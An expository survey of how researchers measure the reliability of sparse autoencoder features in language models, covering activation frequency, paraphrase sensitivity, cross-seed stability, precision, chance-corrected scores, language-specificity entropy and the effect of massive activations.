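# Feature stability and activation probability as tests of interpretability features

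## What a feature is and four ways to measure its reliability

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers inside it. A large language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and transforms that list through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Researchers who can run a model have full access to its activations but no key to what they represent. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once and silence or stimulate any of them.

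A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is a single unit in a decomposition of a model's activations and a candidate for carrying one meaning. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is active, give it a label such as "Arabic script" or "harmful requests", and then use it to explain, monitor or steer the model. This assumes that the feature responds dependably when its meaning is present, and that a second run of the same method would find it again. A label can look sensible even if either assumption is false.

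### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

A neuron, a single position in one of the model's layers, is usually a poor unit to label because it can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations rather than a single axis. The network can still tell its features apart as long as only a few are present at a time. Superposition is a hypothesis, and the paper also argues that training can produce polysemantic neurons without it.

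If features are directions, the task is to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on recorded activations while leaving the language model itself alone. It has two parts. The encoder computes a score for every feature and sets negative scores to zero, an operation with the name ReLU. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations as a weighted sum of feature directions. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use, with the notation slightly simplified:

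fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations for one token, wᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and bias for feature i, fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, c is a constant offset and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training jointly minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ and a penalty on total feature activation. The penalty drives most features to exactly zero on any given token. With more features than neurons, x can be written as a weighted sum of feature directions in infinitely many ways, and only the requirement that few features be active narrows these to sums a person might be able to interpret.

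A dictionary's width is the number of features it contains. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. A feature "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero, and fewer than 300 of the features in the 34-million-feature dictionary fired on an average token.

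Autoencoder designs differ in the rule that decides which features fire. A ReLU autoencoder keeps every positive score. A TopK autoencoder, the design used in *Llama Scope* (2024), keeps only the k most active features on each input and zeroes the rest; k is the active budget. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes any score below it. The choice matters for reliability because, under TopK, a feature can stop firing even when its own score hasn't changed, if other features' scores rise above it.

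An SAE also only approximates a model's activations. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A language model might therefore represent a concept well even if the SAE feature named after that concept tracks it poorly.

### What a list of examples leaves out

A dictionary of a million features is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use another language model for most of the labeling. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the method for neurons in 2023, and it is now standard for SAEs. Researchers first collect passages on which a feature fires. A language model reads them and writes a short description of what they share. A language model then uses only this description to predict where the feature will fire in passages outside the collection. The accuracy of those predictions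 is the feature's automated interpretation score.

The weak point is the collection of passages, because it includes only passages on which the feature fired. If every passage on the list contains a harmful request, the list shows that a harmful request is present when the feature fires, but not how many harmful requests the feature missed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) make this argument with the same example in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They point out that a feature that catches all harmful requests can reveal how the model handles such requests in general, while one that catches an arbitrary few reveals only how the model handles those few. They also found that some features with coherent examples and high automated scores fired on few of the similar texts they tried.

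The prediction step often fails to expose the gaps. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns of an "illusion" of interpretability in which explanations are too broad, with good recall and poor precision, and adds that the automated score in common use depends disproportionately on recall. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of passages matching the explanation on which the feature fires. Suppose a feature that fires only on watermelons is labelled "fruit". The label covers every firing, so its recall is perfect, and a score that depends heavily on recall will be high even though the feature does not fire on apples, pears or plums.

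In the watermelon case, a good feature has a bad label. But a feature that truly tracked fruit and kept missing apples would produce the same numbers. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the written description. They show a language model the activating passages, ask for new ones like them, and check whether the feature fires on those.

### Four measures

Most measures in this field are versions of the activation probability, which is the share of inputs of a stated kind on which a feature fires. The same feature has a different activation probability for each kind of input, such as sentences in Arabic, passages about chemistry, or paraphrases of a particular paragraph.

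With ordinary text as the input, the quantity is the activation frequency, or base rate:

p = P( f(x) > 0 ), for tokens x from ordinary text

Researchers estimate a feature's activation frequency by running the model over a large sample of tokens and measuring the fraction on which the feature fires. The design of a TopK autoencoder limits the average frequency across all features. The autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) keep at most 64 of 16,384 features on each token, so the average feature can fire on at most about 0.4% of tokens. Some features fire far more often than average, and others far less. A high or low frequency doesn't by itself make a feature good, since some meanings are rare, but the other measures are hard to interpret without knowing it.

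Sensitivity is the probability that a feature fires on text similar in meaning to text that already activates it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, write it for paraphrases:

S = E[ P( f(x′) > 0 ) ], for texts x with f(x) > 0 and paraphrases x′ of x

In practice, one rewords each text on which the feature fires and counts how often the feature fires again. A low rate is not always a fault, since a feature that tracks the spelling "colour" should not fire when a paraphrase uses "hue". Huang and colleagues caution that some rare features may encode such details of wording.

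Sensitivity treats firing as all or nothing. Activation strength supplies the missing degree:

m = E[ f(x) | f(x) > 0 ]

Activation strength is a feature's average activation over the occasions when it fires. A feature that fires on a paraphrase at a twentieth of its strength on the original counts as a full success for sensitivity, though its effect on the rest of the model is probably much weaker. Raw strengths are hard to compare between features because each feature has its own scale. An evaluation on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's outlet for interpretability research, divides each activation by the largest value the feature reaches anywhere in the SAE's training data, which puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1.

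Cross-seed stability concerns the autoencoder and not the text. Training starts from random weights, and the seed is the number that fixes them. Researchers train the SAE again on the same activations with a different seed and look for a counterpart to each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues turn this into a probability. They train N + 1 autoencoders that differ only in their seeds and pick one as the anchor. For each anchor feature they then count the number X of other autoencoders that contain a close match:

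r = X / N

A close match is a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the anchor's. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. r depends on this threshold, which is a convention. It estimates the probability that the feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if r is at least 0.95 and unstable if r is at most 0.05. Earlier studies had shown that SAEs with different seeds can learn substantially different features.

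The literature uses "stability" for both properties. Huang and colleagues mean that a feature stays active when the words change, while Gerasimov and colleagues mean that it reappears when the SAE is retrained. Neither property implies the other. A feature for one exact spelling of a word might appear in every retrained SAE and still stay inactive on most paraphrases. Conversely, one SAE might divide the concept of fruit into citrus and everything else, while another divides it by season. Each of these features could activate reliably on reworded text yet have no counterpart in the other SAE. "Sensitivity" is the better term for reliability across inputs, and "cross-seed stability" for reliability across training runs.

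### Precision

None of the four measures shows whether a feature fires on the wrong things. That is the job of precision:

precision = P( x expresses the supposed meaning | f(x) > 0 )

It is the share of a feature's firings that occur on text with the meaning in its label. Anthropic's papers call a closely related property specificity. (In the vocabulary of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* it would be the recall of the explanation, since that work scores the explanation and precision here scores the feature.)

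Bricken and colleagues measured precision for a feature they labelled "Arabic script", which can be checked directly from the characters in the text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Researchers who count every faint firing will therefore report lower precision for the same feature than researchers who count only strong ones.

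A feature can have high precision without having high sensitivity. For example, the Arabic feature did not fire on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic-script feature fired instead.

A feature can also have high sensitivity but low precision. A feature that fires on every passage about watermelons or tax law, and on nothing else, has perfect sensitivity because it fires on every paraphrase of those passages. Its activation frequency is low because both subjects are rare. If the two are equally common, only half of its firings fit the label "watermelons", and precision is the only one of these measures that reveals the problem. Polysemantic neurons have the same problem, and paraphrase tests alone cannot detect it.

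Bricken and colleagues focused mostly on specificity because they thought it mattered more for ruling out polysemanticity. Sensitivity was also harder to measure, according to Templeton and colleagues, because it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias and because a feature may represent something narrower than its examples suggest.

### Correcting for chance

A feature can have a high raw sensitivity score simply because it fires often. One that fires on 90% of all text will fire on about 90% of paraphrases, whatever they mean. Huang and colleagues sort features by activation frequency and place those active on at least half of inputs in a "common" group, whose sensitivity in their GPT-2 autoencoders lay between 0.956 and 0.998. A score of 0.956 is far above chance for a feature that fires on 50% of inputs but barely above chance for one that fires on 95%. Sorting by frequency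 keeps the common features from inflating the average of the rare ones, but it doesn't show how far above chance the scores in the common group are.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, tested whether units in image networks kept responding when a picture shifted or rotated. A unit that is always on would pass any such test, so they compared two rates. The global firing rate G is the share of random inputs on which a unit fires. To get the local firing rate L, they took inputs that drove the unit close to its maximum, altered each one slightly (for instance, by moving up to five frames forwards or backwards in a video), and measured the share of altered inputs on which the unit still fired. The invariance score is L/G. They set each unit's firing threshold so that G was 0.01 where possible, which gives those units the same maximum score of 100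 and makes their scores comparable.

For SAE features, L becomes sensitivity (S), G becomes activation frequency (p), and the score becomes the ratio S/p. This ratio is how many times more often the feature fires on reworded versions of its own texts than on text at large. However, when a feature fires depends on the autoencoder rather than on the researcher's choice, so p varies enormously, and so does the ratio's maximum, 1/p. That maximum is 1,000 for a feature with p = 0.001 but only about 1.11 for one with p = 0.9.

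A second correction puts every feature under the same ceiling:

(S − p) / (1 − p)

The numerator is the amount by which sensitivity exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. The result is 1 if the feature fires on every paraphrase, 0 if it fires on paraphrases as often as on ordinary text, and negative if it fires on them less often. Cohen's kappa has the same form and corrects the agreement between two raters for chance.

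An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. Each of three features is tested on 100 paraphrases of texts that activate it. Feature A fires on 80, feature B on 92 and feature C on 20.

| Invented feature | Activation frequency p | Sensitivity S | Ratio S/p | (S − p)/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.80 | 800 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.20 | 200 | 0.20 |

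Feature B has the highest raw sensitivity. After the chance correction, A is well ahead, and B and C tie at about 0.20. The ratio rightly separates B from C. Feature C fires 200 times as often on the paraphrases as on ordinary text, so it certainly responds to something in those passages, even though it doesn't fire on four in five of them. Feature B fires about as often on the paraphrases as on ordinary text.

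The evidence for B's score is also weaker than the evidence for C's, although the two scores are tied. If the paraphrases are independent, the standard error of B's sensitivity is about 0.027. The correction divides that by 0.1, so B's corrected score is 0.20 ± 0.27, which is compatible with no response to meaning at all. C's is 0.20 ± 0.04. The true errors are probably larger, because paraphrases of the same source text are not really independent. It is sensible to publish S, p and the number of source texts together, and to treat the corrected score as a summary of them.

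Both corrections also require S and p to be counted the same way. Activation frequency is usually the share of tokens on which a feature fires, while a paraphrase test often counts a whole passage as a success if the feature fires anywhere in it. If a feature fired on 5% of tokens, scattered at random, it would fire at least once in about 66% of 21-token passages. Real firings cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but 0.05 is still the wrong baseline. The baseline should be measured on unrelated passages of the same length, using the same counting rule.

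Unrelated passages are arguably the better comparison, because paraphrases share length, register and format with their sources as well as meaning. Huang and colleagues made one such comparison. In their autoencoder before any repair, features active on a source text stayed active on its true paraphrase at a rate of 0.690, only 0.238 above the rate for a mismatched paraphrase. Chance was therefore about 0.45, and the score corrected for chance is about 0.43.

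## How often and how strongly features fire in ordinary text

The easiest evidence to collect about a feature is how often and how strongly it fires in ordinary text. Researchers use these measurements to decide which features to leave out of a study, to find features specific to one language or topic, and to check whether a label fits weak activations as well as strong ones.

### Frequency filters

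Many studies discard some features before they start. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) picked 205 features by hand for *ContextBench*, a benchmark of methods that write text to activate a chosen feature. The features came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They discarded candidates that fired on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens because results for a feature that is almost always on or almost always off could be hard to interpret. They did not claim that such features are meaningless.

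Limits like these don't carry over from one dictionary to another. The GPT-2 autoencoders trained in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) activate 64 of their 3,072 features on each token, so the average feature fires on about 2.1% of tokens, above the upper limit. In the 34-million-feature dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, the average is below 0.0009%, under the lower limit. Graham and colleagues allowed for width when they sorted their features into bands. "High density" meant above 0.5% for Gemma Scope and above 0.061% for Llama Scope, whose dictionaries are eight times as wide. But they give the same outer limits for both.

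Templeton and colleagues called a feature "dead" if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their 1-million-feature dictionary were dead, as were 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. They expected better training to reduce these shares, so they evidently regarded dead features as waste. But whether a feature counts as dead depends on the sample. If firings are independent, a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size. Delisle and Tan used a stricter cutoff, keeping only features that fired on more than about 0.094% of roughly 106,000 activations.

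### The dispute over dense features

SAEs contain a number of dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and in some cases on as many as half. Dense features look like a failure of the method, which is supposed to produce rare, specific features. People who read the passages that activate a dense feature often can't say what the passages have in common. Researchers disagreed about whether these features were a by-product of training. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith proposed a way to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which Rajamanoharan coauthored, argued against removal.

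In their main test, they took an SAE from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense features span, which is the set of all directions those features can combine to produce. They deleted this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training itself created dense features, the new SAE should have had about as many as the first, but it had far fewer. Deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. The cause therefore lies in the language model's activations. This doesn't show that dense features mean anything, since a strong but uninformative signal in the activations would give the same result.

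The geometry of these features explains part of their frequency. An SAE feature cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that swings both ways, one for each half of the line. Sun and colleagues looked for such pairs with the score

sᵢ = maxⱼ [ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ], for j ≠ i

where w is a feature's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. Two features that point in almost opposite directions have two cosines near −1, whose product is near 1. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. (Two near-duplicates would score just as high, but the researchers found none.) When a quantity has some value on every token, one half of the pair or the other will usually be active.

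They then tried to identify what the dense features track. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. As expected, these fire constantly, because every token has a position. Others in early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the", with a score of about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In layer 25, close to the model's output, 21 dense features, about a fifth of the layer's dense features, raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A few affect how spread out the model's prediction is over possible next tokens.

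The features in one group are hard to label because their meanings seem to change from passage to passage. In layer 12, for example, two opposed features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one member of such a pair and asked a judge model which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the best-performing pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. These features may mark whichever topic is currently under discussion, which an activation probability for any fixed topic would miss.

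The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Most of the interpretation also concerns a single model. The evidence is enough to reject high frequency as a test for defects, but it doesn't show that any particular dense feature is sound. Leaving dense features out of a study of specific concepts is still reasonable. Penalizing them during training is riskier, because the activations would still contain the position and prediction signals, and the SAE would have to represent them some other way or fail to reconstruct them.

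### Language activation probability entropy

A feature can have a low base rate but a high activation probability on one kind of text. Graham and colleagues list a cue for Danish as an example of a low-density feature, but it presumably fires on much of a Danish newspaper. The best-known way to compare activation probabilities across languages is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced for neurons.

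They fed each model about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of up to seven languages and estimated, for every neuron, the probability of a positive activation in each language k:

pₖ = P( a > 0 | text in language k )

They then divided each probability by the neuron's total over all languages, so that the results add up to 1:

qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₗ)

The score is the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

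LAPE = − Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

The score is 0 if a neuron fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, ln l, if it fires equally often in all l languages. Neurons with low scores are candidates for being language-specific. An example with four invented neurons and three languages illustrates the score.

| Invented neuron | English | French | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.426 |
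| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.819 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.099 |
| D | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.426 |

Neuron A's probabilities add up to 0.90, so its shares are 0.056, 0.889 and 0.056. French contributes 0.1047 to the entropy and the other two languages 0.1606 each, for a total of 0.4259. Neuron C has the maximum possible score for three languages. Neuron D fires a hundred times less often than A but has the same score, because dividing by the total removes all information about how active a neuron is.

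To exclude cases like D, Tang and colleagues count a neuron as specific to a language only if its activation probability in that language exceeds the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. For the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. A meets this threshold, but D does not. The method is designed to find neurons that track a language as a whole, and it will overlook most neurons that track something within a language. For example, it excludes a neuron that responds faithfully to a French construction found on 2% of French tokens.

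The neurons classed as "language-specific" were the 1% with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 of the 2.29 million in the largest LLaMA-2 model. The chosen cutoff sets this total, so it doesn't measure how common such neurons are. The counts by language are more informative. French, Spanish and Indonesian each had just over 6,000 neurons, while English had only 836. The counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so the average "language-specific" neuron belonged to about one and a half languages.

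The researchers also tried simpler rules, including one that picked neurons active on more than 95% of a language's tokens, without comparing languages. Another kept the entropy but replaced the probability of firing with the mean activation. When they switched off the neurons each rule selected, only those from the original method did damage mostly confined to the intended language. How often a neuron fired was therefore more useful for finding language-specific neurons than how strongly it fired.

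### Dependence on the choice of languages

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, object that a LAPE score depends on which languages are compared. Suppose neuron A also fires on 75% of Spanish tokens. Adding Spanish to the comparison raises its score from 0.426 to 0.921 and the maximum from 1.099 to 1.386, so A moves from 39% to 66% of the maximum. A looked specific to French because the first comparison contained no other Romance language.

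Real models contain many such neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) applied LAPE to newer models and 21 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Dutch shared a similar portion of its neurons with Afrikaans. A study that included Swedish but no other Scandinavian language would probably have labelled many of those 290 neurons Swedish. Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan each had more neurons and shared few with languages written in the Latin alphabet, so the labels on their neurons should depend less on which languages a study includes.

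The choice of languages seems to matter less for where the neurons are. Tang and colleagues found them concentrated at both ends of LLaMA-2, with about 7,000 in the second layer alone. Gurgurov and colleagues, who used a longer list of languages, found few in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and a peak in layers 27 and 28. This difference more likely comes from the model than from the longer list, because Mondal and colleagues also found a late concentration when they ran LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B with the original seven languages. Layer 28 accounts for 942 of their neuron-language assignments, and the three lowest layers together account for 57.

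### From neurons to SAE features

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted the method to SAE features under the name SAE-LAPE. They compared 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, using TopK autoencoders that keep 32 of about 131,000 features per token. SAE features are much sparser than neurons, so they changed the selection rules. A feature had to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language or more. It then counted as specific to every language in which its activation probability was at least half of its highest, and they kept the features with exactly one such language. (The 50% rule compares probabilities between languages. It has nothing to do with activation strength.)

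The first rule keeps the frequent features that the usual frequency filter removes. The average feature in these dictionaries fires on about 0.024% of tokens, and SAE-LAPE retains only features that fire roughly 400 times as often as that in some language. A filter like the one in *ContextBench* could remove many of them, depending on how much of each language its sample contained.

The 98% rule is partly redundant. Examples averaged about 40 tokens, and a feature firing at random on 10% of tokens would already fire in 98.5% of examples that long. The rule mainly excludes features whose firings cluster, such as one for French legal vocabulary that fires often in a few examples and never in the rest.

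Out of about two million features, 540 met all the conditions. The conditions could have selected none, whereas a bottom 1% cutoff always selects some. Andrylie and colleagues also used the features to identify the language of passages in a separate dataset. They counted which language's features fired most, and their results were comparable to those of fastText, a standard language classifier. The objection about the list of languages still applies, because with Spanish in the comparison, a feature with neuron A's probabilities would count as shared.

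The number of languages in which a feature fires does not establish what the feature represents. The features' automated interpretation scores had a median of 0.75 to 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5. When the predicting model predicted that a feature would fire, it was right 85% of the time on average, but it found only 64% of the cases in which features did fire. The descriptions of two features that SAE-LAPE assigned to English do not mention English. One mentions filler words and conversational fragments, and the other mentions the numbers, dates and conjunctions of formal prose. The features may respond to a style of English writing, or the describing model may have failed to identify that all its examples were in English.

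### A feature for paradoxes

Counts of how often a feature fires are less reliable when the sample is small. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model 85 prompts: 32 paradoxes, 24 contradictions, 12 underdetermined puzzles and 17 coherent statements. The prompts came from 17 cases, such as "This sentence is false", each with three rewordings and a coherent control. Lee then searched a published SAE with 16,384 features for those that were most active on a single class. Feature 753 fired on three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on none of the other prompts.

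Feature 753 fired on three of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and none of the other 53. Its entropy across the four classes is zero, the best score LAPE can give, but the thresholds of both LAPE and SAE-LAPE would reject it. If the prompts were independent, three firings out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%, and no firings out of 53 with a true rate as high as 5.5%, so the ranges overlap. Three prompts drawn at random from the 85 would all be paradoxes about 5% of the time, so if 100 features each fired on exactly three prompts, about five would look like feature 753 by chance. The prompts also aren't independent, and all three firings could come from rewordings of one paradox.

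Lee calls the analysis exploratory for similar reasons. Lee used the same 85 prompts to select the features and to show their selectivity, and did not validate the labels on an independent corpus. In a set this small, a few surface patterns could produce high specificity. Some of the more frequently active candidates also correlated with the overall size of the model's activations, at up to 0.91. Such a feature could have a higher average on paradoxes simply because the model's activations were larger there overall. Lee does not claim to have found a paradox detector and presents the candidates as features to test on a larger corpus.

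### Strong and weak activations

A feature's label is usually based on the passages that activate it most strongly, and it may not fit the others. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues tested this for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet. They sampled roughly 1,000 activations of each and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the feature's description. Texts that activated a feature strongly all matched closely, but the match worsened as activations weakened. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired strongly on mentions of the bridge and weakly on other bridges and tourist sights. A feature for transport infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to pass a part through.

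Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for why weak activations fit a feature's label less well. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the concept might have central and marginal cases. The SAE might separate neighbouring features imperfectly, features that are not quite at right angles might interfere with each other, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in weak activations. Discarding weak activations loses information if they represent low confidence or marginal cases, but removes noise if they come from interference. Templeton and colleagues leaned towards discarding the weakest ones, because they had seen that rounding these to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. They also noted that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour.

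The four features are a favourable sample, because the researchers chose them for their straightforward interpretations, and the ratings do not measure sensitivity.

### What counts as firing

As with the Arabic-script feature, precision depends on the cutoff for firing. For example, a hypothetical feature has a maximum activation of 10 and is above zero on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. Its label fits 20% of the 700 activations below 1, 60% of the 200 between 1 and 5, and 95% of the 100 above 5.

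| A token counts if the activation is above | Tokens | Activation frequency | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 1,000 | 1% | 36% |
| 10% of the feature's maximum | 300 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 50% of the feature's maximum | 100 | 0.1% | 95% |
| the feature's 90th percentile over all tokens | 1,000 | 1% | 36% |

Moving the cutoff from zero to half the maximum makes a poor feature look excellent, but it discards 260 of the 355 firings that fit the label. A paper that reports precision at a high cutoff should therefore report sensitivity at the same cutoff. A single extreme activation can also distort cutoffs based on the maximum, by raising the maximum and making almost every other activation look weak.

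A 90th-percentile cutoff has no effect in this example, because the feature is at zero on 99% of tokens and so its 90th percentile is also zero. Percentiles are better suited to neurons, which in most language models take negative as well as positive values. Mondal and colleagues proposed a 90th-percentile cutoff for neurons because negative activations can also carry information, so zero need not mean "off". A ranking by this rule selected largely different neurons from LAPE. However, the paper's definition is flawed because it takes the percentile from the neuron's own activations in the language in question. Read literally, this means every neuron exceeds its cutoff on 10% of inputs. The cutoff can distinguish neurons only if it comes from a wider pool of activations, which seems to be what the accompanying text describes.

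Even with a cutoff of zero, whether a feature counts as active depends on the autoencoder's design. Features in Gemma Scope must exceed a JumpReLU threshold, and TopK features must be among the k largest on the same token. For dense features, any cutoff may be misleading. When Sun and colleagues looked for features that track position, they ignored the firing threshold and measured the projection of the activations onto each feature's direction, because they suspected the direction carried the information whether or not the feature fired.

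### Massive activations

Massive activations also complicate measures of strength in many language models. These are enormous values that a few activations take on a few tokens, often the first in the text, and they can be almost the same whatever the text is about. They draw the model's attention mechanism towards those tokens and dominate any statistic that gives more weight to larger numbers. Delisle and Tan examined the middle layers of ten models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

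This inflates the usual score for an SAE's accuracy. If w is PC1's share of the variance and U is the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, then

U(total) = w · U(PC1) + (1 − w) · U(rest)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and U(rest) is about 1/(1 − w) times U(total). For Qwen-2.5-7B, that factor was about 890. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside PC1, which should contain most of what distinguishes one text from another.

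Massive activations also put the wrong features at the top of importance rankings. Delisle and Tan defined a feature's importance as the increase in the model's prediction error when they set the feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. One would expect the features that matter most to the model to be the easiest to find again.

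Their explanation is that an SAE can build PC1 in many ways. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction at right angles to it. One feature along v is enough to rebuild a signal of size 2a, but two features along v + u and v − u do it equally well:

a(v + u) + a(v − u) = 2av

The u parts cancel. TopK training does not penalize the size of activations, so it does not favour the single feature, and each training run produces a different set. Delisle and Tan call the members of such a set tiles, and each model had between 38 and 106 of them. Removing one tile looks catastrophic because its partner's u part is no longer cancelled. In four models, the researchers removed only the parts of the top features that lay outside PC1 and reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

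Activation strength has the same problem. When all feature directions have the same length, a feature whose cosine with PC1 is 0.2 needs five times the activation of a perfectly aligned feature to contribute the same amount along PC1. A list of the strongest features could therefore consist largely of tiles. Firing counts are affected too. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1, which left almost no room for features that follow the content of the text.

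The remedy is to subtract the PC1 part from the activations, train the SAE on the rest and add the PC1 part back to its output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Pythia-1.4B, with one pair of describing and scoring models, the automated interpretation score of the most important features rose from 0.551, barely above chance, to 0.732. The scores fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so the remedy does not always make features more interpretable. For an existing SAE, dropping features aligned with PC1 from the ranking improves recurrence about as much without changing the dictionary, and removes at most 4% of the live features.

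Not every model or dictionary needs this. The two Gemma 2 models had the lowest PC1 shares, 78% and 70%, and their top features already recurred at rates of 87% and 92%. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11% of the variance and the problem disappeared. Among published dictionaries, unexplained variance outside PC1 was typically about 99 times the reported total in Qwen Scope, a collection for the Qwen models, when the test included extreme activations, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. A quick check of PC1's share shows whether a layer is at risk. In Lee's paradox study, one direction held 92.2% of the variance at the layer with the candidate features and tracked the size of the activations almost perfectly. After Lee scaled every prompt's activations to the same length, that direction's share fell to 26.1%.

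Removing PC1 mostly changes which features rank highest. Across the whole dictionary, the share of features that recur in another training run stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the most important features but not most of the instability in other features.

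## Whether a feature fires again on text with the same meaning

Counting how often a feature fires in ordinary text cannot show how often it fails to fire where its meaning occurs, because nobody has marked all those places. To count these misses, researchers need texts that they know share a meaning. They can express one meaning in several wordings and look for units that respond to all of them, or they can choose a feature and collect new texts that resemble the ones on which it already fires.

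### Neurons that survive rewording

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, and used reworded versions of each fact to remove false hits. A fact such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin" is an instance of a relation (capital). ParaRel, an expert-curated dataset, supplies several sentence templates for each relation, with a blank for the answer. The researchers kept only relations with at least four templates, which left 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates each, and 27,738 facts.

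For every prompt, they scored each neuron by its contribution to the right answer:

A = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's activation on the prompt, P(z) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is held at z, and P′ is the slope of P. The expression equals P(a) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer falls when the neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the expression in 20 steps, then kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score for that prompt.

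This first list includes neurons that respond to a prompt's grammar or to one of its words. These neurons should differ from prompt to prompt if the prompts are varied enough, while neurons for the fact itself should recur. The researchers therefore kept only neurons that appeared on the lists for more than a set share of the fact's prompts. They started the share at 70% and adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the facts of a relation averaged two to five neurons each. Because the final figure of 4.13 neurons per fact results from this tuning, we can't infer from it how many neurons a fact needs.

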